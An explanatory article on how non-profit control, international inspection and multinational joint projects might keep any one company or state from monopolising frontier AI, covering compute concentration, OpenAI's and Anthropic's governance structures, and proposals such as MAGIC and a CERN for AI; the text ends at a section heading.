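# Non-profit control and international inspection of frontier AI as safeguards against monopoly

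## What it would mean to monopolise frontier AI

Non-profit control and international inspection are two proposals for preventing any one company or government from monopolising frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. Non-profit control would give final authority over a developer to a body with no financial stake in it. International inspection would let outside officials check what a developer is building, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear material. A more ambitious proposal is a joint project, an AI developer that several states own and govern together. All three are proposed because very few organisations can build frontier models. In late 2026 three American companies lead, and a larger group of Chinese companies follows some months behind.

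Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models. Analysts measure the compute used to train a model in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. An H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, performs at most roughly a thousand trillion of these a second when training a model. Analysts often measure a developer's total capacity in H100-equivalents. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A developer with one million could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the same time.

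Training sets a model's weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions or more) that determine how it responds. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish theirs as open weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run or modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### Three kinds of monopoly

Monopolisation, in this debate, means that one actor, or a small group acting together, holds AI capability that others can neither roughly match nor check. Checking it means seeing how the holder uses it and being able to stop misuse. By this definition, a developer with a two-year lead is not a monopolist if inspectors and courts can halt its work, and neither is an unaccountable developer with five equal rivals.

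People use the word for three situations that are worth keeping apart:

- A market monopoly exists when one firm makes most of the sales of AI services and can set the price.
- A capability monopoly exists when one developer's models can do things that nobody else's can. The developer need not sell them. A laboratory that kept its best model in-house could have a capability monopoly without a single customer.
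- A monopoly of political or military power exists when whoever directs the AI can override governments, armies or voters, because nothing they have stands up to it.

Competition authorities police market monopolies, but they have few tools for dealing with a model that its developer never sells, and even fewer for one that a government runs.

A hypothetical case shows how a market monopoly can turn into a monopoly of power through steps that, until the last, look like ordinary business success. Suppose a company sells the best coding agent, an AI system that writes and tests software on its own. Banks, hospitals and ministries build their systems with it, and within two years the company takes most of the world's revenue from such tools. It spends the money on long-term chip contracts, which leaves its rivals waiting for chips. Its next model is good enough to do much of the company's own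 research, so the company keeps that model in-house for a year and pulls further ahead, until it has a capability monopoly. The in-house model can also find flaws in almost any software, including the software in power grids and weapons, and repair or exploit them. The chief executive can then offer a government protection that it can't get elsewhere, and set the terms. Alternatively, the company's home government could take control of the model and hold the same advantage over every other state.

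A company's path to monopoly can fail if customers leave, rivals catch up, chip suppliers favour a competitor, or a government steps in early. A state could also bypass the market and build a frontier model itself. How much to worry about the commercial route depends on how strongly frontier AI development tends to concentrate in a few companies.

### Why development concentrates

The final training run is only a small part of the cost of developing a frontier model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Epoch AI had earlier forecast that the largest single training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which would shut out all but the best-funded organisations.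 In that analysis, hardware made up 47–67% of development costs, research staff 29–49%, and energy no more than 6%.

Spending has since risen well above the 2024 figures. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, examined the prospectus that Anthropic published in October before selling shares to the public. The company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, nearly four times OpenAI's rate two years earlier.

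Turning money into capacity takes time, because frontier AI work needs specialised chips in very large data centres. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at that point, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use.

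This leaves Anthropic in an awkward position, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its computing, have invested heavily in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own needs first. To protect itself, it has booked capacity years ahead, on a scale few others could attempt. Forlini puts its commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion. Kahn, who includes chip leases, puts them at up to $750 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, at roughly $800 billion. Even the lowest figure equals the up-front cost of fourteen one-gigawatt data centres. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026 alone.

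The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also grown, by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page. Spending on compute has grown faster at both leading start-ups, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Unless computing has become much more expensive, their share of total computing power is rising.

Revenue from one model pays for the next. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, and its research computing cost about 60% of that. By Mowshowitz's count, it still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it raised from investors. A newcomer without customers has to raise the whole sum from investors or a state. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, although groups such as Alibaba and Tencent can draw on their other businesses.

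The remaining cause is newer, and there is less evidence for it. AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so the developer with the best model can use it to build a better one sooner. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this central to its business plan, under the name "closing the loop", and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled roughly every month. That figure does not show how much faster the research goes.

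If the speed-up turns out to be large, a lead of a few months can become a wide gap in ability. When an ability doubles every six months, a follower three months behind has about 70% of the leader's level. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, a follower still three months behind has one eighth of the leader's level.

### How concentrated the frontier is in late 2026

The number of leading AI developers depends on how they are measured. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, calls the frontier largely a contest among three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with dozens of capable developers in China behind them. Measured by compute, there are five leading developers. Epoch AI's middle estimates for December 2025 were 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's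 laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. The ranges around the top two estimates overlap so much that either company could have been ahead.

None of these companies has a monopoly today, and there is good evidence that the leaders are close together. On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its composite index and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57. Six models from five companies, one of them Chinese, came first on at least one of the index's nine tests. Three weeks later newer models had overtaken both Opus 5.5 and Astra. A company can also catch up quickly, as Google did. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google went more than seven months without a new proprietary model above its lighter Flash class, then drew level with GPT-6 Astra at the end of September. By mid-November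 it had released four models in seven weeks, and the latest ranked third in the world in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

Falling prices support the same conclusion. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance has fallen around five- to tenfold a year. More recently, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Sol equals GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's top scorer three weeks earlier, at about 15% of the cost per task. Kahn also notes that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut usage or leave with little or no notice.

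Followers also have some advantages. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns from the leader what works can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost, because most research spending goes on finding that out. Epoch AI also judges that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, which leaves many chips that a well-funded challenger could in principle rent or buy.

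*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of Chinese open-weight models by counting the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the best one's score. On 3 December 2026, the best was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the gap was 93 days. It had been 64 days when the weights were released a month earlier, and it grows daily until the next release. On a different index, Epoch AI finds that open-weight models of any origin have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

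Other tests show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page puts open-weight models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October so that 60% of it used private test sets or held-out answers, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The gap may have grown because followers do better on tests whose questions are public, but the rebuilt index also changed the mix of tasks.

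All these figures compare released models. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lead that counts towards a capability monopoly could be longer than outsiders can measure. Close rivalry among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also does not rule out a monopoly controlled by a government. All three are American companies, and if Washington directed them together, they would act as a single group. This prospect is most worrying for smaller states that depend on American or Chinese models.

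### Ownership, inspection and the number of projects

The proposals to prevent monopolisation would change who owns the developer, who inspects it, or how many projects exist. Most combine at least two of these changes.

Ownership determines who can overrule a developer's managers, and for what purpose. The mildest safeguard is to make the developer a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. A stronger one is to give a non-profit or a trust a special governance share, which carries control rights, such as electing directors, but little or no claim on profits. OpenAI and Anthropic both have arrangements of this general type. In a joint international project, states are the owners.

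Inspection affects whether others can check a developer. The inspector might be a national regulator, an international agency, or an embedded evaluator, meaning an outside safety assessor who works inside the company with standing access and the right to publish. Inspection does not change who owns a developer or reduce the leader's advantage, so it protects outsiders only if somebody can act on what the inspectors find.

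The number of frontier AI projects affects whether others can match the leader. Several strong developers can keep up with one another, but they also race, and each is another place from which someone could steal a dangerous model. A single joint project deliberately has no rival that can match it, so protection against monopoly depends entirely on whether its member states can check it from within. People who agree that monopoly is dangerous disagree most sharply about whether to rely on those internal checks.

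| Position | Who owns the developer | Who inspects it | How many projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit control | Investors, with control rights in the hands of a non-profit or trust | Mainly the controlling body itself | Several |
| One international project | Member states jointly | Member states, through the project's governing bodies | One |
| Inspected plural development | Private or state owners, as now | An international inspectorate | Many |
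| Allied lead | Mostly private companies in the United States and allied countries | National governments | A few, all on the allied side |
| Open models | Anyone | No fixed inspector; outsiders can examine the weights | As many as possible |
| Private ownership | Shareholders | National regulators, within limits | As many as the market supports |

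## Non-profit control of private developers: legal design and the case for it

Defenders of non-profit control hope it will change how hard a company races to build a model that nobody else can match, and what the company does if it succeeds. The company can still raise private money, sell its products, and build such a model.

### The case for a developer with a public purpose

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a charity with no shareholders. Two of its founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in their founding statement, *Introducing OpenAI*, that OpenAI would develop AI for humanity's benefit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They argued that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, but that when it did, the world would need a leading laboratory that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

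An ordinary company finds it hard to give up profit for the public's benefit, however decent its managers are, because its shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive. A board that withheld its best product for a year for the sake of people who are neither customers nor investors could expect shareholders to vote it out. If a body with no stake in the profits elects the directors instead, they can turn down money without losing their seats.

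OpenAI set out what it might do with this freedom in its charter of April 2018. The charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". It also feared that late-stage development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

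Ordinary investors would be very unlikely to accept such a promise, since their money would go to help a competitor. But OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival deserved help, and keeping the promise would nearly merge two of the strongest projects, which would ease the race but concentrate capability further.

Anthropic makes a more modest case for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its board. The trust is meant to help directors balance investors' interests against the public's when the consequences of a decision "reach far beyond Anthropic". Its designers called it "a kind of modest experiment" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) and hoped it would serve both profit and the public good.

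The founders repeated the argument in a November 2026 letter to new shareholders, which *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) summarises. They reserve the option of moving more slowly to make their systems safer, even if rivals gain. They give the example of a model that they at first held back from wide release because its hacking abilities had gone too far. They also rule out advertising in Claude, because advertising would create pressure to maximise the time people spend with Claude. These are statements of intent, and Vonk warns against reading a prospectus as a promise about the product.

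### The legal devices

A charity must use its assets for the purpose in its founding documents, and nobody may take the surplus as profit. It has no owners to hold it to that purpose, and members of the public usually can't sue, so enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general. They can take a charity's directors to court and oppose a transfer of its assets. OpenAI answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. But a charity cannot sell shares, and by 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for compute.

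They therefore set up a capped-profit company, in which investors and staff could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of their stake, set at 100 times for the first investors. Anything above the cap belonged to the charity, whose board also controlled the company. Only a minority of the charity's directors could hold a stake at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

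A cap that high matters only if the company succeeds on an extraordinary scale. Suppose investors put in $10 billion under a 100-fold cap and the company pays out $3 trillion. The investors keep $1 trillion and the charity gets $2 trillion. If the company pays out only $1 trillion, the charity gets nothing. A charity that instead owned 26% of the shares would get $780 billion of the larger payout and $260 billion of the smaller one.

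A public benefit corporation has no cap on investors' returns. Delaware law requires its directors to balance profit, the public purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects, but does not specify how much weight each deserves. Courts will generally uphold an informed decision by disinterested directors unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The law therefore protects a board that wants to forgo profit but does little to force a board to do so.

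A special governance share lets its holder, a charity at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic, enforce the company's public purpose by replacing directors who neglect it.

Control of the board does not guarantee that outsiders share in extreme profits. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that a company bind itself, years in advance, to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. On their illustrative scale, a company would give away nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of profits above 10%. If world product were $100 trillion, a company with annual profits of $2 trillion would owe $209 billion.

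A company might sign while it thinks such profits unlikely, because the promise then costs little and earns goodwill. But the clause redistributes money without transferring control. A company could honour it in full and still hold a capability monopoly that no outsider could check.

### OpenAI since October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation and dropped the caps on investors' returns. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26% of the equity.

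The Foundation also holds a Class N share, which gives it "almost complete control" over who sits on the company's board, according to Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. It could therefore sell all its ordinary stock and still choose the directors. The same share gives it sole authority over "safety and security decisions". Bracy, who belongs to a coalition that campaigns for tighter oversight of OpenAI, points out that the company's articles do not define that phrase.

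The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before they let the restructuring go ahead. California's, Rob Bonta, said in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would keep charitable assets to their intended purpose and OpenAI in the state. The main terms on control are these:

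- The company's public purpose must match the Foundation's mission.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only that mission, and not shareholders' returns.
- The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures. It can also halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
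- OpenAI must give advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, says these protections are stronger than those in earlier proposals, under which the charity would mainly have made grants. But she sees a weakness in having many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". However, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who became a Foundation director in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

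The terms could also change. If the structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, an expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the terms.

### Anthropic since its flotation

Anthropic was never a charity, so it had no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. It was already a public benefit corporation when it went public in November 2026, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists five classes of stock, of which only Class A was sold to the public in the offering.

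| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F (one share) | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the remaining directors | None |
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | The other 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
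| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The board has seven seats. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust elects four of the directors, one of whom needs extra approval. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose their successors by majority vote after notifying a committee of the company's board. One of the five trustee positions was empty when the company went public. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other trustees as Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive, who chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Stubbs.

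The trustees' power lies mainly in choosing directors. They also advise the company's leaders on major decisions, but the prospectus expressly denies them authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, so any four of the seven control it, as Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out. If they cannot form a majority, the vote follows the split among Class A holders. Issuing more stock does not dilute the founders' 50.1%, and the share lapses only when fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, an arrangement that companies once favoured as a defence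 against hostile takeovers, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

It is harder to establish who can overrule the trust. The designers wrote in 2023 that a supermajority of stockholders would act as a check on the trustees, and that the required supermajority would grow over time. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, written shortly before the flotation, loops (2026) found no override in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) also reported that the rules governing the trust were still undisclosed.

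Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. This matters because the founders have a large financial stake, and the trustees' claim to authority is that they have none. By Lichtenberg's figures, each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that, which would still leave about $4 billion.

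### A board that wants to delay a profitable model

Suppose a company has finished a model that would earn several billion dollars a month, and most of its directors want to delay its release for six months.

Stokel-Walker explains that an internal group at OpenAI assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, or a designated alternative decides whether the model is safe enough to release. If the board disagrees, it can order Altman to wait and dismiss him if he refuses. Investors who want the revenue can't replace the directors, because the Class N share gives that power to the Foundation. Investors could sue, but directors acting on safety grounds could answer that the 2025 terms forbid them to consider shareholders' returns.

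The Foundation could reverse the delay by appointing a new company board. Because so many of the same people sit on both boards, it would probably do so only if its directors changed their minds or its board's membership changed. Even then, the safety committee could withhold the model on its own authority. To overrule the committee, the Foundation's board would have to persuade the committee's members or replace them, and two attorneys general would be entitled to ask for its reasons.

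The delay is less secure if the directors' worry is monopoly. The model might be safe to use but give OpenAI, or the American government, power that no one else could resist. It is unclear whether holding it back would then count as a safety and security decision. If it does not, the committee has no clear right to intervene, and the directors must balance the mission against shareholders' returns. They could still choose to wait, but the 2025 terms would not require it.

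At Anthropic, a full board can impose the delay with four votes, so the trust's directors could outvote the other three. They may have to raise the matter themselves. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such a release. Public shareholders cannot reverse the board's decision, and Amazon and Google have no vote. The founders' 50.1% does not let them remove the trust's directors. But the trustees could replace those directors with people who favour release, and on Mowshowitz's reading the founders and employees together could overrule the trustees.

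The trust also has to fill its seats. Kingston, a business ethicist, notes that trust-appointed directors first became a majority in April 2026. One of them resigned in May, and loops found the seat still empty in early October. That left three directors from the trust and three from shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties, so he and the other two shareholder directors could have blocked a delay.

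Investors and suppliers can put pressure on a board even if they have no vote. According to Zinner, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from the end of September 2026 under contracts that are nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is about $5.9 billion a month, slightly more than its monthly revenue in the third quarter, and a delay would not postpone the payments. The roughly $117 billion that Anthropic raised in November would cover them for well over a year, so it can afford to wait for now. Several suppliers also have contractual rights over its financing, though Zinner found no sign that any had used them to apply pressure. Staff can also apply pressure by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and took him back within days.

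### Rivals outside the structure

Even a delay that overcomes these obstacles applies to only one company. According to Raschka, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the proprietary leaders in early December 2026. If that gap held, anyone with enough hardware could be running a model of similar ability before a six-month delay ended. By then, customers would have moved to competitors, some of which have no body like the Foundation or the trust overseeing them.

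In its charter, OpenAI acknowledged the danger of a race, but it promised to stop competing only with a rival that was careful about safety, and it did not say what it would do about a reckless one. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, Anthropic accepts the same limit. It will admit embedded evaluators unilaterally, but it will not slow frontier AI development unless the rest of the industry does too.

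## One international project: designs and the case for it

A careful company acting alone cannot stop its rivals from releasing whatever it holds back. Supporters propose a joint project, owned by several states, as an answer to this problem.

### The case for building together

Companies at similar levels of ability can't easily stop to check their work, because whoever stops falls behind. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, argues that a single project far ahead of everyone else could take its time, because even a rival that ignored safety would be too far behind to catch up. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) similarly argues that, during a period of very rapid AI progress, a developer with no close competitor could pause for a few months at a time and would feel less pressure to build dangerous military systems.

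Pooling would also help with safety. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, points out that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one company, and perhaps not the one with the most dangerous model. In a joint project, each lab's experts would try to break the others' models before release. Outside scientists could study the inner workings of the leading model under secure conditions, which they can rarely do now.

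The last argument for an international project is that it would be more likely to share the benefits of very capable AI. Everyone is exposed to the risks, so everyone has a claim to some of the gains, but neither a company answering to shareholders nor a government pursuing its national interest has much reason to honour that claim. A group of states with different interests would find it harder to withhold the technology from everyone else. Each member would also demand checks on how the others use it, for fear of being dominated. Critics worry, however, that the project could itself become the monopolist.

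Some of these benefits depend on the project being exclusive, meaning that its members also stop frontier AI development everywhere else they can. A non-exclusive project can pool safety research and share what it earns, but the race continues with one more developer.

### MAGIC, the only lawful developer

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the clearest example of an exclusive design, a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to train the most advanced models. They think inspecting finished models comes too late, because a model might become dangerous during training, and somebody must be able to stop it then.

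Member states would enforce the monopoly by controlling access to compute. They would order cloud providers to refuse any training run above a threshold, provisionally 10²⁴ FLOP, and would check one another's enforcement. Later they would track advanced chips in a directory and cut off exports to states that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue.

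The threshold was strict even in 2023. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the threshold. A developer with a million H100-equivalents running at 40% of their peak speed would now pass the threshold in about 42 minutes. Hausenloy and colleagues expect to lower it over time, because better algorithms reach the same ability with less compute. The members would then have to watch more and more organisations.

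Work inside the consortium would go slowly. Researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to redesign them so that people could predict their limits. They would build something stronger only after proving the last design safe, and if they could not prove it, they would stop and wait. The first products would probably be scientific tools, for example in medicine, whose results cost almost nothing to share with every member. Any country could join the ban, but only vetted researchers would do the most sensitive work. They would work in separate compartments, on computers cut off from the internet, and could go to prison for leaking.

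*Taking control* (2023), which also sets out the proposal, presents MAGIC as a way to put powerful AI under democratic oversight. How much oversight members had would depend on the voting rule, which Hausenloy and colleagues don't specify. They also give no budget and set aside whether states would agree to the ban.

### Projects that would grow to dominate

Other designers would start with a smaller group and leave private companies in business. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, from the research organisation Forethought, takes its model from the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. Most earlier writers looked to CERN, the European physics laboratory, or to the Manhattan Project. The paper offers Intelsat as a neglected alternative because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses, rather than scientific or military ones.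 The paper does not claim that Intelsat is clearly the better model, or that a multilateral project is the right approach.

"Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan matters even more, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group so that China can join more easily later. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be.

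This comes close to an exclusive project. Members could train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project only with its approval, and only if they let it verify that the model would not automate much of AI research. Countries that stayed out but kept to the same limit would share 10% of the equity and could buy access to the project's models. Countries that refused the limit would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

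The founders would also need protection from the United States, which might seize the data centres once they held something valuable. Half the computing would be outside American territory, and leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. Forethought describes the plan as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

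Belfield gives the allies less control. His model is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allied money and companies, and which became notorious for delays and cost overruns. In his partnership, the United States would make the decisions after consulting its allies, who could object or take their money, chips and researchers elsewhere. He would still allow private frontier training, but chip designers would sell their newest products to the partnership first, and perhaps only to it, so companies outside would have to use older hardware.

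Belfield compares this partnership with a private project and a purely American one. In his judgement, it ranks first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse. He ranks it second to the American project on security and last on feasibility.

Brundage would begin with the companies. His "5-4-5 plan" is named for its target levels on existing scales for security, safety and capability. The partners would first make their data centres secure enough to keep the most capable states from stealing model weights (level 5). Then they would work out how to keep very capable models safe (level 4), and only then combine their efforts to build the strongest AI they could (level 5). No partner would have to take a large risk at the start. One company might commit 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Brundage wants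 the United States to lead and every country to join eventually, and he thinks the partners cannot put off the question of China for long.

### Projects for countries that are behind

Two further plans are for countries that don't expect the United States to share control. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* for "bridge powers", states with real strengths in AI but too little money or compute to keep up alone. By their figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

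They argue that such states face a choice between dependency and weakness. A country that runs its hospitals, ministries and factories on American or Chinese models depends on a supplier that could copy sensitive data, raise prices, keep its best models at home or threaten to cut off the service. A country that avoids this by using less AI falls behind in productivity, science and defence. By pooling compute, researchers and data, bridge powers could build models that none of them could build alone.

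Open-weight models look like a third option, since no supplier can switch off a copy that a country already holds. But Abecassis and colleagues argue that licences can forbid military or commercial uses, and that governments will probably block the release of open models once they become dangerous enough. Governments have not done this so far, but the best open-weight model is Chinese, and its developer could keep the next one closed.

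The European plans take their name from CERN. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for a "CERN for AI", and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed design. The institution it proposes would specialise in trustworthy general-purpose AI and spend at least a quarter of its resources on basic research into reliability. It would run sensitive programmes in-house and spread the rest across universities and companies in the member states.

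The institution would restrict access to its models as they became more dangerous. It would publish the weights of early models, license later ones to approved firms, and run the most dangerous only on its own computers. Companies could pay for research and license the results, but they would only advise on how the institution was run.

| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Allied partnership | 5-4-5 plan | Bridge-power partnership | CERN for AI |
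|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to all states | US and eight allies, then others | US and democratic allies | US and allies first, eventually all | Mid-sized economies | EU and nearby states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada |
| Funding | Member states; no budget given | Shares sold to states and companies | Governments, companies and investors | Pooled resources; no budget given | Money, compute, data and staff from members | €30–35 billion over three years, mainly from the EU, states and private partners |
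| Voting rule | Not given | By equity; two-thirds for major decisions | US decides after consultation | Open; wider consent for higher stakes | Open | Partly by investment; weighted supermajority for major decisions |
| Site | One neutral place, such as Singapore | Half in the US, half in other founding states | US | Possibly several data centres | A few core facilities | Central hub and several computing sites |
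| Security | No internet connection; vetted staff | Divided weights and shutdown switches | US security agencies in charge | Protection against the strongest states before scaling up | Computing in members' own hands as far as possible | Two tiers, with sensitive work in-house |
| Access to models | Safe results for all members | Paid remote access for states that keep the limit | Remote access, or weights for licensed national operators | Remote access to the best; freer access to weaker ones | Probably licences for members | Open, licensed or hosted, depending on danger |
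| Private companies | No frontier training | Contractors and non-voting shareholders | Partners with a share of the profits | Early partners; commercial terms open | Users of the models and sources of data | Funders, licensees and advisers |

### Who could start or stop a training run

Suppose six states own a project. A holds 52% of the shares, B 14%, C 12%, D 10%, E 7% and F 5%. The first four founded it. They are deciding whether to train a much larger model.

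| Voting rule | Who can pass the run | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote; simple majority | Any four states | Any three |
| Votes by share; simple majority | A alone | A alone |
| Votes by share; two-thirds | A with any two others, except E and F together | A alone; B, C and D together; or any four without A |
| Votes by share; two-thirds, plus two-thirds of the founders | A with any two of B, C and D | A alone, or any two of B, C and D |

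CERN uses the rule in the top row, under which C, D, E and F could commit the project to a run that A opposed, although they own only 34% of it. A country that paid for half the project would be unlikely to accept that. With a simple majority of shares, A would decide every vote alone. The founders' condition gives power to medium-sized members, since C and D can together stop A with 22% of the shares. But it gives none to E and F, because their votes can never change the result. Under all three share-based rules, A can halt the project by itself.

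Forethought's proposal would give the United States 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% together. Major decisions, including releasing weights, deploying a model and setting limits on the values it learns, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. Training runs don't count as major decisions, so the United States could start one alone if it followed a general safety policy, which would itself need a two-thirds vote.

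The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out the founders' condition, and this omission could let the United States carry every major decision without an ally. Companies may buy shares but not vote with them. If companies bought all of the 23% on offer to later investors, and the project counted only the shares that can vote, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is enough to carry those decisions.

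### Cost, speed, talent and secrecy

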